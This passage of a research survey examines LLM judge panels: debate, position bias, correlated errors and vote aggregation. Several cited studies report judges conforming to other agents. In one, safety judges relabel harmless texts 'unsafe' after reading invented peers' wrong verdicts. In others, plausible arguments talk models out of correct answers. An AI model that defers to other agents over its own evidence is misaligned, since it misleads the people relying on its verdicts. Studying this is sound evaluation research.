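The rule has another problem when a judge must choose between A and B, because three votes can never all differ. The nearest equivalent is a two-to-one split. In those cases, debate did slightly more harm than good for Llama and clearly more for Ministral, where it corrected 8 wrong answers but made 16 correct ones wrong. Three different verdicts are possible if ties are allowed, but this study did not test whether debate helps judges in that situation.

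Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also asked Llama to criticise its answer and decide whether to change it. On the 127 questions with unanimous votes, it chose to change its answer every time, so its response couldn't be used to identify which questions needed a debate. The prompt called for a reason the answer might be wrong, which may have made the model more likely to change it.

### Token probabilities as a warning signal

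Token probabilities offer a signal that needs only one call. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, use them to decide when a lead model should consult another:

1. The lead model answers alone. If it seems confident, its answer is final.
2. Otherwise, a second model challenges the answer and the lead model revises it.
3. If the lead model still seems unsure, another model offers support and the lead model revises again. It can then turn to a stronger model.

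The lead model counts as unsure if either of these conditions holds for the tokens of its answer:

$$\min_k \log p_k < \tau_{lp} \quad \text{or} \quad \max_k H_k > \tau_h$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the answer's $k$-th token, and $H_k$ is the entropy at that token, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more alternatives. The developer sets the two thresholds $\tau$. Yoa and colleagues report that this method matched the accuracy of full multi-agent systems on reasoning benchmarks while using about 1.3 times the tokens of a single agent.

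They also prove that the gain over the lead model alone is at least

$$P(\text{unsure}) \times \rho \times \delta$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that a consulted model gives a helpful, correct response, and $\delta$ is how much such a response raises the lead model's chance of being right. If the lead model is unsure on 20% of items, half of its consultations bring a correct response and each of those adds 20 percentage points, then overall accuracy rises by 2 points.

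The proof assumes that an unhelpful response does no harm on average. If the other half of the consultations each lowered the lead model's chance by 20 points, the gain would disappear. This assumption can fail badly, as it did in Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard and when judges gave up correct verdicts that Dutta and Moharir challenged.

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for token probabilities. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's first round on GSM-Hard, Qwen's stated confidence averaged 99.1 out of 100 when its answer was right and 97.6 when it was wrong.

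Token probabilities are also less useful for judges that reason before giving a verdict, because they reflect only one chain of reasoning. A judge that compares answers could instead start a debate whenever its verdict changes when the answers are swapped. This check takes one extra call and would catch many close or order-dependent verdicts, but it would miss cases where the judge prefers the wrong answer in both orders.

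## How debate changes a judge's biases

When swapping two answers changes a judge's verdict, debate is useful only if it makes the verdict depend less on their order. Ma and colleagues found that after a single round of debate, verdicts changed more often when the answers were swapped, and also after three other irrelevant changes to the prompt. Their measure doesn't show whether the judges became more biased or just less predictable.

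### A judge and a critic

The debates had two participants, a judge and a critic, based on roles from ChatEval. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 and explained its scores. The critic then pointed out weaknesses in that assessment and gave its own scores. The judge could keep or revise its scores, and the exchange continued for three rounds. The answer with the judge's higher final score won, and equal scores counted as a tie.

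Ma and colleagues applied their four changes to the prompt (swapped answers, a longer answer, a claimed majority and reasoning first), and both participants saw the changed version. They tested 480 comparisons from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set of answer pairs labelled with human preferences.

The table shows the consistency rate on MT-Bench when the answers swapped places, for debates in which one model played both roles.

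| Model | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.821 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.733 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 32B version) | 0.772 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.702 |

Single judges are already sensitive to order. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLMBar, their flip rates were 12% to 15% for MiniMax judges and 32% for the smallest Qwen3 model. Debate raised the flip rates of all four models in the table, mostly in the first round.

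The experiment tested all 72 combinations of nine judge-critic pairings, two datasets and four prompt changes. Consistency fell in the first round for every combination, by an average of 8 percentage points. By the third round, it had risen above its starting value for only two.

### More bias or more noise

The consistency rate counts every changed verdict, whatever its direction. If debate strengthened a bias towards long answers, verdicts should move towards the lengthened answer, but a move away from it would lower the rate just as much.

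Debate could also lower consistency without any bias. Suppose the discussion reverses the judge's verdict at random with probability $c$ in each run. If the first verdicts match on a share $s$ of items and there are no ties, the final verdicts match on a share

$$s\left[(1-c)^2 + c^2\right] + 2(1-s)\,c(1-c)$$

For DeepSeek-V3, random reversals of about 9% of verdicts would be enough to lower consistency from 0.821 to 0.715. The same 9% also comes close to three of the four average falls across all pairings and both datasets:

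| Change to the prompt | Average consistency before debate | Actual fall in round 1 | Fall from 9% random reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 0.83 | 11.1 points | 10.9 points |
| Answers swapped | 0.78 | 9.4 points | 9.2 points |
| One answer lengthened | 0.74 | 8.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Claimed majority | 0.73 | 4.4 points | 7.6 points |

Given this match, noise could explain the published falls in consistency without debate having strengthened any particular bias. For the claimed majority, consistency fell less than random reversals alone would predict. The match doesn't prove that noise caused the falls, because the calculation ignores ties and treats all items alike.

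Ma and colleagues do not report repeating any debates with an unchanged prompt, which would have measured the noise directly. They used a temperature of 0.01, which limits variation within a single call. But in a debate, a small difference in the judge's first explanation can change the critic's reply, and then the judge's next scores.

Either explanation is a problem for someone using the judge, because its verdict was less stable after a debate than before. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, since voting over several debates would help only with random reversals.

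### A critic with instructions to disagree

The critic's prompt encouraged it to disagree with the judge, and Ma and colleagues strengthened this instruction because smaller models didn't criticise reliably. How much the criticism changed the judge's consistency depended on which model was the critic. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, consistency on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped fell in the first round from 0.772 to 0.754 with Llama as the critic, and to 0.594 with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic.

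Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of assigned roles from the effect of discussion in *Beyond Consensus*. They had two copies of a model score Korean essays and news summaries from 1 to 5, then exchange scores and reasons over four further rounds. They then averaged the two final scores. In one version, one copy was told to be strict and the other to be lenient. In another, both had the same neutral instructions. The table gives averages over six models, including two from the Qwen3.5 family. The error is the root-mean-square difference from human scores.

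| Method | Mean essay score | Error on essays | Error on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.486 | – | – |
| Single judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.682 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.884 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.900 | 0.935 | 0.813 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.249 | 0.733 | 0.687 |

Most of the harm came from assigning roles to the judges. The strict and lenient judges' final score was well below the midpoint of the scores each role gave alone. Two neutral judges stayed much closer to the single judge, though they still did slightly worse on essays. Song and colleagues measured closeness to human scores, not stability, so their result can't show how much of the fall in consistency came from the critic's instructions, but it does show that assigned roles can shift a debate's verdicts in one direction.

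A participant can also have too much influence just by never giving way. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in ChatEval debates and gave some participants authoritative roles. The authorities gained influence by holding their positions while the others adjusted. A critic that objects in every round could influence a judge in a similar way.

### Meta-judges and a critic without position bias

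Meta-judges avoided most of the loss in consistency. In Ma and colleagues' second design, a meta-judge read the separate judgments of two to four models. Consistency averaged 1.4 percentage points lower than for a single judge across all settings, while the first round of debate lowered it by 8 points.

Consistency when the answers were swapped did not fall significantly, and larger pools of models sometimes improved it. With four models in the pool and the meta-judge writing its own verdict, consistency on CALM-Alignment rose from 0.793 to 0.854 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.809 to 0.859 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama's barely changed, at about 0.82. Gains on MT-Bench were smaller, between 0.4 and 2.6 points.

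Part of GPT-4o-mini's improvement comes from access to steadier judges, since Llama alone had a consistency of 0.823 on CALM-Alignment. The meta-judge also needed five calls, compared with one for a single judge. The experiment didn't include a majority vote among the same four judges, which would have shown whether the meta-judge itself added anything.

The pool gave less protection against claims that a majority favored one answer. When the meta-judge selected an existing judgment, consistency with such a claim present fell by about 3 points on average. Every judge in the pool had read the same claim, so the meta-judge had no unaffected judgment to choose.

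In a third experiment, the critic was a Qwen1.5 model modified with PINE, a method from *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*. PINE changes how the model processes the two answers so that their order in the prompt doesn't affect it. The judge was unmodified. The table shows how consistent the judge was when the answers swapped places.

| Judge and dataset | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 3 |
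|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MT-Bench | 0.793 | 0.817 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o-mini, CALM-Alignment | 0.793 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MT-Bench | 0.814 | 0.802 | 0.821 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CALM-Alignment | 0.823 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

These results are far better than those of ordinary debate, with which GPT-4o-mini scored 0.648 on MT-Bench. The gains over no debate are small, and Llama lost 3.5 points on CALM-Alignment. With about 450 items, each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

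The experiment also had no control that used the same Qwen1.5 model as a critic without PINE. Changing the critic can make a large difference by itself. With Llama as its critic, GPT-4o-mini ended at 0.765 on MT-Bench, 12 points higher than when it was its own critic. Some of PINE's apparent benefit could therefore come from Qwen1.5 being a less persuasive critic.

Adding the PINE model to a meta-judge's pool made little difference. Meta-judges selected its judgments less often than they would have by chance, possibly because the older model's explanations of its verdicts were less convincing.

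The order of the arguments in a debate can affect a judge's decision, as can the order of the answers. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), reading a debate raised a Gemma judge's accuracy from 77.0% to 94.8%, but reading the same arguments in reverse order lowered it to 29.3%. By contrast, *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) reports that changing which debater spoke first left 96.7% of final labels unchanged on a document-relevance task.

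### Asked again, shown answers or given reasons

A judge in a debate gets a second chance to answer, sees other verdicts and reads the reasons for them. Any of these could change its verdict. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated the three using multiple-choice questions. Five copies of GPT-4o first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro independently. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions:

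- it saw only its own earlier answer and a request to reconsider
- it also saw the other copies' answers
- it saw their answers and their reasoning

This gave Hao and colleagues 5,200 first answers to follow. They counted a change as caused by the other copies' answers only if the copy had kept its own answer when simply asked to reconsider. They counted a change as caused by reasons only if the copy had also kept its answer after seeing the others' answers.

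| Source of the change | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | 1,923 (37.0%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 960 (18.5%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reading their reasons | 487 (9.4%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Another 1,687 answers never changed, and 143 changed in ways that fit none of the three groups. Being asked again accounted for the most changes and the largest net improvement. Among the changes that required reading reasons, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

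Over all 4,900 questions, the judges' first vote was right on 76.22%. The vote was right on 77.35% both after they reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

Some changes in the second and third rows are probably noise. On a different test, GPQA-Diamond, three identical first calls at temperature 0 gave different answers in 22.4% of pairwise comparisons. A copy that kept its answer when asked once to reconsider might have changed it if asked a second time.

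The share of changes caused by asking again also varies widely, so the 37% can't serve as an estimate for judges. On GPQA-Diamond, "answer again" changed 8.8% of answers and "reconsider" changed 16.7%. On the MMLU-Pro questions where each model's copies disagreed, "reconsider" changed 11.9% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. In Dutta and Moharir's test of judges, a neutral request to reconsider changed none of 200 verdicts.

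A plausible argument can persuade a model to accept a wrong answer. In a follow-up test, Hao and colleagues gave models one peer's wrong answer, sometimes with a plausible argument for it. They chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. Adding the argument raised the share of answers that matched the peer's from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. A critic that must argue against a correct verdict may produce this kind of argument.

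### The same test with judges

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) used similar controls for a judging task. Seven judges from different providers, including Claude Haiku and Kimi K2.6, decided whether computer programs were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

A second look without any information from other judges produced 79.6% of that rise in unanimity. Showing each judge the others' verdicts without reasons produced 91.5%. Judges changed about as many verdicts in both conditions, so seeing the others' verdicts mainly affected the direction of the changes. Even when the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of the changes they caused followed the random majority.

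These figures describe the easier programs. Shu dropped a program from later rounds if any judge's response had no readable verdict, which left 291 of the original 600. Of the programs dropped in the first round of debate, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 split, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Debate might affect the missing close calls differently.

### When the majority is wrong

A change in a known direction is better evidence of bias than a fall in consistency. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, measured such a change in six open models. Each model decided whether texts were safe, then judged them again after reading messages from six invented peers. The peers all gave the wrong label in one version and abstained in the control.

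| Condition | Harmless texts the average judge called unsafe | Harmless texts a majority vote called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After six peers abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After six peers said "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

Abstaining peers alone increased the false alarm rate by 20 points, so comparing the false majority with a judge working alone would have exaggerated the majority's effect. The false majority added another 31 points, and voting made the result worse because most judges shifted in the same direction. When peers disagreed with a judge's verdict, the judge switched to "unsafe" 75.3% of the time but to "safe" only 16.8% of the time.

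In a small test of newer models, with about 40 harmless texts per dataset, the false majority changed 8% to 20% of GPT-4.1-mini's correct verdicts and 12% to 58% of GPT-5.4-mini's, depending on the dataset. The peers' responses were all fixed text, so the test didn't measure live debate, but a judge in a real debate with six mistaken peers reads much the same thing.

### How a small preference can grow

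Debate can also strengthen a bias that all the judges share from the start. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model from physics. Let $m_t$ be the panel's average lean in round $t$, from −1 when every judge picks one answer to 1 when every judge picks the other. Then

$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{J m_t + h}{T}\right)$$

where $h$ is each judge's own preference, $J$ is how strongly it follows the others, and $T$ is the amount of randomness. If $J$ is greater than $T$, even a tiny preference grows until most of the panel agrees.

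For example, with $h = 0.05$ and $T = 1$, a judge working alone picks the favoured answer 52.5% of the time. If $J = 1.5$, repeated discussion raises this to about 94%. With $T = 3$ instead, the rate after discussion is near 52%. The formula assumes a very large panel. In a small one, the change from weak to strong agreement is more gradual.

Okawa tested the idea with panels of six identical judges, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which compared answers written by those same two models. At a temperature of 0.1, the panels quickly settled on a bias towards their own model's answers, which was weaker at 0.8 and 1.4. Low temperatures also reduced agreement with human labels. A low temperature makes a single judge more repeatable, but in a debate it may strengthen a shared bias. Ma and colleagues ran all their debates at a very low temperature but didn't measure this kind of bias.

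Current models may be less likely to change their answers during debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling debate 50 opinion questions in groups of two or three. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly changed how much agreement the models expressed, but the models ended with the option they had started with in 92% to 97% of comparisons. If judges behave the same way, debate would destabilize their verdicts less than it did with the 2024 models, but it would also correct few wrong ones. However, opinion questions have no right answer, and a model might change its verdict more readily when another judge points to a specific error.

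## Shared errors in panels of judges

Voting and debate both depend on some judges being right when others are wrong. If every judge on a panel misreads a criterion in the same way, voting keeps the mistake and no judge challenges it in a debate. Error correlation, the degree to which judges err on the same items in the same direction, therefore limits how much a larger panel can help.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

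Suppose $n$ judges score an answer. Each judge's score is right on average and has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of judges has the same error correlation $c$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, show that the variance of the average score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)c\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent scores would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

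$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)c}$$

Eight judges with an error correlation of 0.3 are worth 8/3.1 = 2.6 independent ones. However large the panel, its worth can't exceed $1/c$.

| Judges | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

For right-or-wrong verdicts, a developer with some labelled items can measure the correlation between two judges from their error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$:

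$$c = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

Two judges that are each wrong on 20% of items would both be wrong on 4% of items if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 10%, the correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375.

The effective number of judges is exact for the variance of an average score but only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. It also leaves out any bias that the judges share on every item, which averaging doesn't remove.

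### How correlated the errors are

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority label among 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

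All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while Condorcet's theorem, which assumes independence, predicts more than 99.9%.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, 4.5 points better than the average judge but almost the same as the best one, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The best judge on the second dataset was Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, so a developer would need labelled examples to know which judge to pick.

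Some of the correlation comes from the items, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree about. When people split almost evenly on an item, judges that all choose the less popular reading are all counted as wrong. But the corresponding effective numbers for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8, and human disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent voting on MNLI.

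Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, attributes much more to difficulty. Over 27,842 items, the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. Adjusting for each item's difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers measure difficulty differently. Zinner used an item-response model, which normally estimates difficulty from the models' own right and wrong answers, while Kohli used disagreement among people. If an item is easy for people but hard for models, Zinner's method treats the models' errors as the result of difficulty, while Kohli's counts them as shared errors. Either way, the judges are wrong on the same items, and a vote can't correct them.

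Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that a shared provider or architecture makes errors more correlated. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

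### Three copies of one model

Judges' errors should be especially correlated when all the judges are the same model. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested such a panel on 1,950 examples from six fact-checking datasets. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents with different roles decided whether the supplied evidence supported a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim.

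The agents gave independent verdicts, then read one another's arguments and answered again. Two matching verdicts decided the outcome. The skeptic could veto a claim only if there was no majority.

Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini judge, so the differences below don't separate the effect of debate from the effect of changing the model. The last two columns show how much the share of correct verdicts changed for supported claims and for unsupported ones.

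| Dataset | GPT-5 mini alone | GPT-5.5 panel | Difference | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Composed | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

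Only the differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are statistically reliable. The gain on Composed means little in practice, because the panel scored about as well as a judge that always answers "unsupported". Each Composed example joins four claims that must all hold, and the panel correctly labelled only 3.8% of the supported examples.

Results depend heavily on which model serves as the single judge. A reasoning model judging alone reached 90.9% accuracy on VitaminC, 5.6 points above the debating panel, but scored 73.4% on WiCE, well below GPT-5 mini.

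Ji concludes that the panel mostly moved the threshold for calling a claim supported. The RAGTruth results fit this well, because the panel was stricter there and $d'$, which measures how well a judge tells supported claims from unsupported ones, barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.85. The VitaminC results fit less well. The panel accepted many more supported claims while its accuracy on unsupported ones barely fell, and $d'$ rose from 1.88 to 2.29. GPT-5.5 Chat may be better at that task than GPT-5 mini.

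### Little new in the second round

The agents added little when they answered again. Ji converted each argument into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far each second-round argument was from what the agents had already written. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means no difference. The median distance was 0.088 from the other agents' arguments and 0.145 from the agent's own earlier argument, which suggests that agents partly repeated one another. Embeddings can miss a small but decisive change, such as a corrected date, so a few of these arguments may have been more useful than their distances imply.

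Access to the earlier round seemed to help on WiCE. Agents that could see all of it scored 83.6%, and agents that couldn't scored 78.8%.

The panel's verdicts also depended on who spoke first. Accuracy on SciFact ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% across the six speaking orders, and the best order only matched GPT-5 mini. Panels leaned towards "unsupported" when the skeptic started and towards "supported" when the advocate did. On the other datasets, accuracy varied by 1.6 to 4.0 points, and some of that is probably noise.

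The agents' errors were correlated despite their different roles. The correlation between the advocate's and the domain expert's errors was 0.67 to 0.93, depending on the dataset. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on WiCE (0.29), but the other two agents could outvote the skeptic. Using each dataset's average correlation in the formula, the three agents are equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.4 independent judges.

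### Better prompts and fewer debates

Ji also tried to improve the panel by rewriting the role prompts. An automatic search produced seven alternatives, which Ji tested on 120 new items. The panel got 64 right with the original prompts and 71 with the best alternative. The original panel had abstained on all seven extra items, and abstentions counted as wrong. The gain is not statistically significant after correcting for the testing of seven alternatives.

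The panel misjudged the other 49 items under every set of prompts, and in 40 of them it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. No other set correctly judged an item that the best set missed, so a vote among the sets could not have beaten the best one, however Ji had weighted it.

A small test of selective debate had more encouraging results. Ji trained a model to predict, from the first verdicts and their confidence, when more debate would do harm. On WiCE, debating only the most promising 5% of examples turned a 1.95-point deficit against GPT-5 mini into a 0.58-point lead. In a separate trial with 50 examples per dataset, selective debate used 24% to 45% fewer tokens with no detectable loss of accuracy, though a trial that small could easily miss one. The method also chose when to consult a different model, so its benefit may not come from debate.

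### Eight different models reviewing papers

Ji suggests that panels need different models or different evidence. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested different models on a demanding judging task, reviewing 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Up to eight models from different families wrote reviews. The experiment then followed the usual stages of peer review, with a rebuttal, a discussion among the reviewers and a decision by an area chair, who weighs the reviews.

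Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

By the formula, eight models worth 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would have an error correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 if the human reviewers were independent and individually as accurate as the models. The true correlation is probably higher, because human reviewers share some errors too.

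The shared errors persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. This agreement made the panel look more certain, even though its accuracy had not improved.

Mueller tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. This result is a stronger warning than Ji's because the panel already had the variety that Ji recommends.

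Mueller also found that the pooled reviews from all eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised. The main measure didn't count valid problems that only the models noticed, so it can't show whether the models or the human reviewers found more.

Newsroom America reports that nine AI systems acting as area chairs unanimously disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison needs care because the conference had based its decisions on those human reviews, which should therefore lead to the same outcome more often. Conference decisions are also an imperfect measure of a paper's quality.

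### Two models from different backgrounds

The strongest evidence for mixed panels comes from a task where models have different knowledge. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries and asked models whether the characters' behaviour was acceptable under a local rule of etiquette, with yes, no or neither as the possible answers. This task is close to checking an output against a written criterion.

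Ki and colleagues tested debate in all 21 pairs of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two models in each pair gave verdicts, exchanged feedback once and answered again. If they still disagreed, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters read the debate and decided. The final verdict was more accurate than either model's single-pass verdict in 20 pairs, and it was also more accurate than self-revision in 20.

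The larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, accounts for some of this. Without its decisions, both debaters beat their own self-revision in only 9 pairs. Gemma scored 79.2% when it judged the stories alone, and debate matched that in only two pairs. A variant that let each model choose between reviewing its own answer and debating reached 80.4% with one pair, only slightly better than Gemma alone. A developer who can run the larger model would usually do as well by asking it once as by making six or seven calls for a debate.

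The published accuracies allow an estimate of the error correlation for each pair. The table lists the estimates for Llama 3, which scored 63.7% alone, with each of its six partners.

| Partner | Partner alone | At least one right before debate | Estimated error correlation | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3 | 63.5% | 87.5% | −0.03 | 75.4% |
| SeaLLM 3 | 68.1% | 82.4% | 0.27 | 75.7% |
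| Gemma 2 | 68.9% | 82.6% | 0.27 | 79.7% |
| Yi 1.5 | 70.7% | 77.3% | 0.55 | 74.7% |
| InternLM 2.5 | 67.8% | 74.8% | 0.60 | 74.7% |
| Aya 23 | 65.8% | 72.9% | 0.64 | 77.0% |

Judges whose errors are weakly correlated could correct many of each other's mistakes, but they don't always do so in debate. Llama 3 and EXAONE 3 made almost unrelated errors, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 87.5%. Their debate scored 12 points lower.

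Aya 23 shows the opposite: it made many of the same errors as Llama 3, yet its own verdicts were right 77.5% of the time after the exchange. That is higher than the share of stories on which at least one model had started out right, and 9 points higher than Aya's result with self-revision. Feedback from a different model evidently helped Aya find correct answers that neither model had at first. This is one of the clearest signs in this literature that an exchange can do so, although it comes from small models and a single task.

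Other evidence on mixing models is less favourable. Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams did slightly worse on average with debate than with a vote of the same size. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a meta-judge that read separate verdicts from different models kept more of its consistency than debating judges did. This suggests that mixed panels may be more useful if the judges don't confer.

### Passing on only the dissent

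Another way to limit repetition is to control what the judges read. Nguyen and colleagues added a filter to debates among four copies of a small model. After each round, the filter selected the responses that disagreed most with each other and with the majority. The copies then read only those responses, unchanged, along with the majority answer and a measure of each response's uncertainty.

Averaged over six tests, the filtered debates were 2.1 to 9.7 points more accurate than ordinary debate, depending on the model. They beat a majority vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points. But the vote used only the first four answers, while even one filtered exchange takes more than twice as many calls. Nguyen and colleagues also reported the better of two rounds, which favours debate.

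Preserving disagreement explains only part of the improvement. On arithmetic, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 46.3% with ordinary debate and 79.7% when the filter kept dissenting responses. It still scored 73.0% when the filter kept similar responses instead. Most of this gain must have come from something other than dissent, perhaps from giving a small model less to read.

HH-RLHF, the preference dataset, was again the test closest to judging. The filter beat a vote by 0.6 to 2.3 points with three of the models but lost by 4.7 with Falcon3 7B. All the scores were near or below the 50% expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar way of passing on the most varied responses in their larger test of judges, and it did harm in more cases than it helped.

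### Counting similar judges for less

A developer can instead keep the same judges and change how their votes count. Suppose a panel has five judges that are each right 70% of the time, but three of them always give identical verdicts. Those three always form a majority, so the panel is also right 70% of the time. If the three share one vote and the other two judges err independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

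Real judges overlap only partly, so the discount has to come from data. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, warn that a method which wrongly treats judges as independent can be confidently wrong. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. With each vote $x_i$ coded as 1 or −1 and the unknown right label as $y$, such a model has the form

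$$P(x \mid y) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i h_i(y)\,x_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,x_i x_j\right)$$

The $h_i$ terms describe how each judge votes depending on which label is correct. The $J_{ij}$ terms describe how much judges $i$ and $j$ agree beyond what their individual reliability would predict. In a more flexible version, the $J_{ij}$ terms also depend on the correct label.

The method needs no human labels. It estimates how likely each item is to be positive, uses those estimates to update the judges' reliability and overlap, and repeats. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* gives results for ten judges at temperature 0:

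| Task | Plain majority | Weighted vote | Correlation-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a retrieved text | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Quality of a summary | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

The method improves on the weighted vote, which gives more reliable judges more weight, by 6.9 to 9.8 percentage points. These gains are much larger than most gains from debate, and they require no extra calls once the verdicts exist. The method needs enough judges and items to estimate the overlaps between judges, so it suits a team with a large log of past verdicts better than one with a single item to decide.

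The published comparison leaves out the best single judge, which matched or beat the whole panel in Kohli's tests. It also uses the method's best variant for each task, and a developer without labels wouldn't know in advance which variant that is.

Kohli was more pessimistic about combining votes. Weighting judges by accuracy, or using the standard Dawid-Skene method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the correct labels. Both methods treat the judges' errors as independent, so these results don't rule out success for a method that models shared errors.
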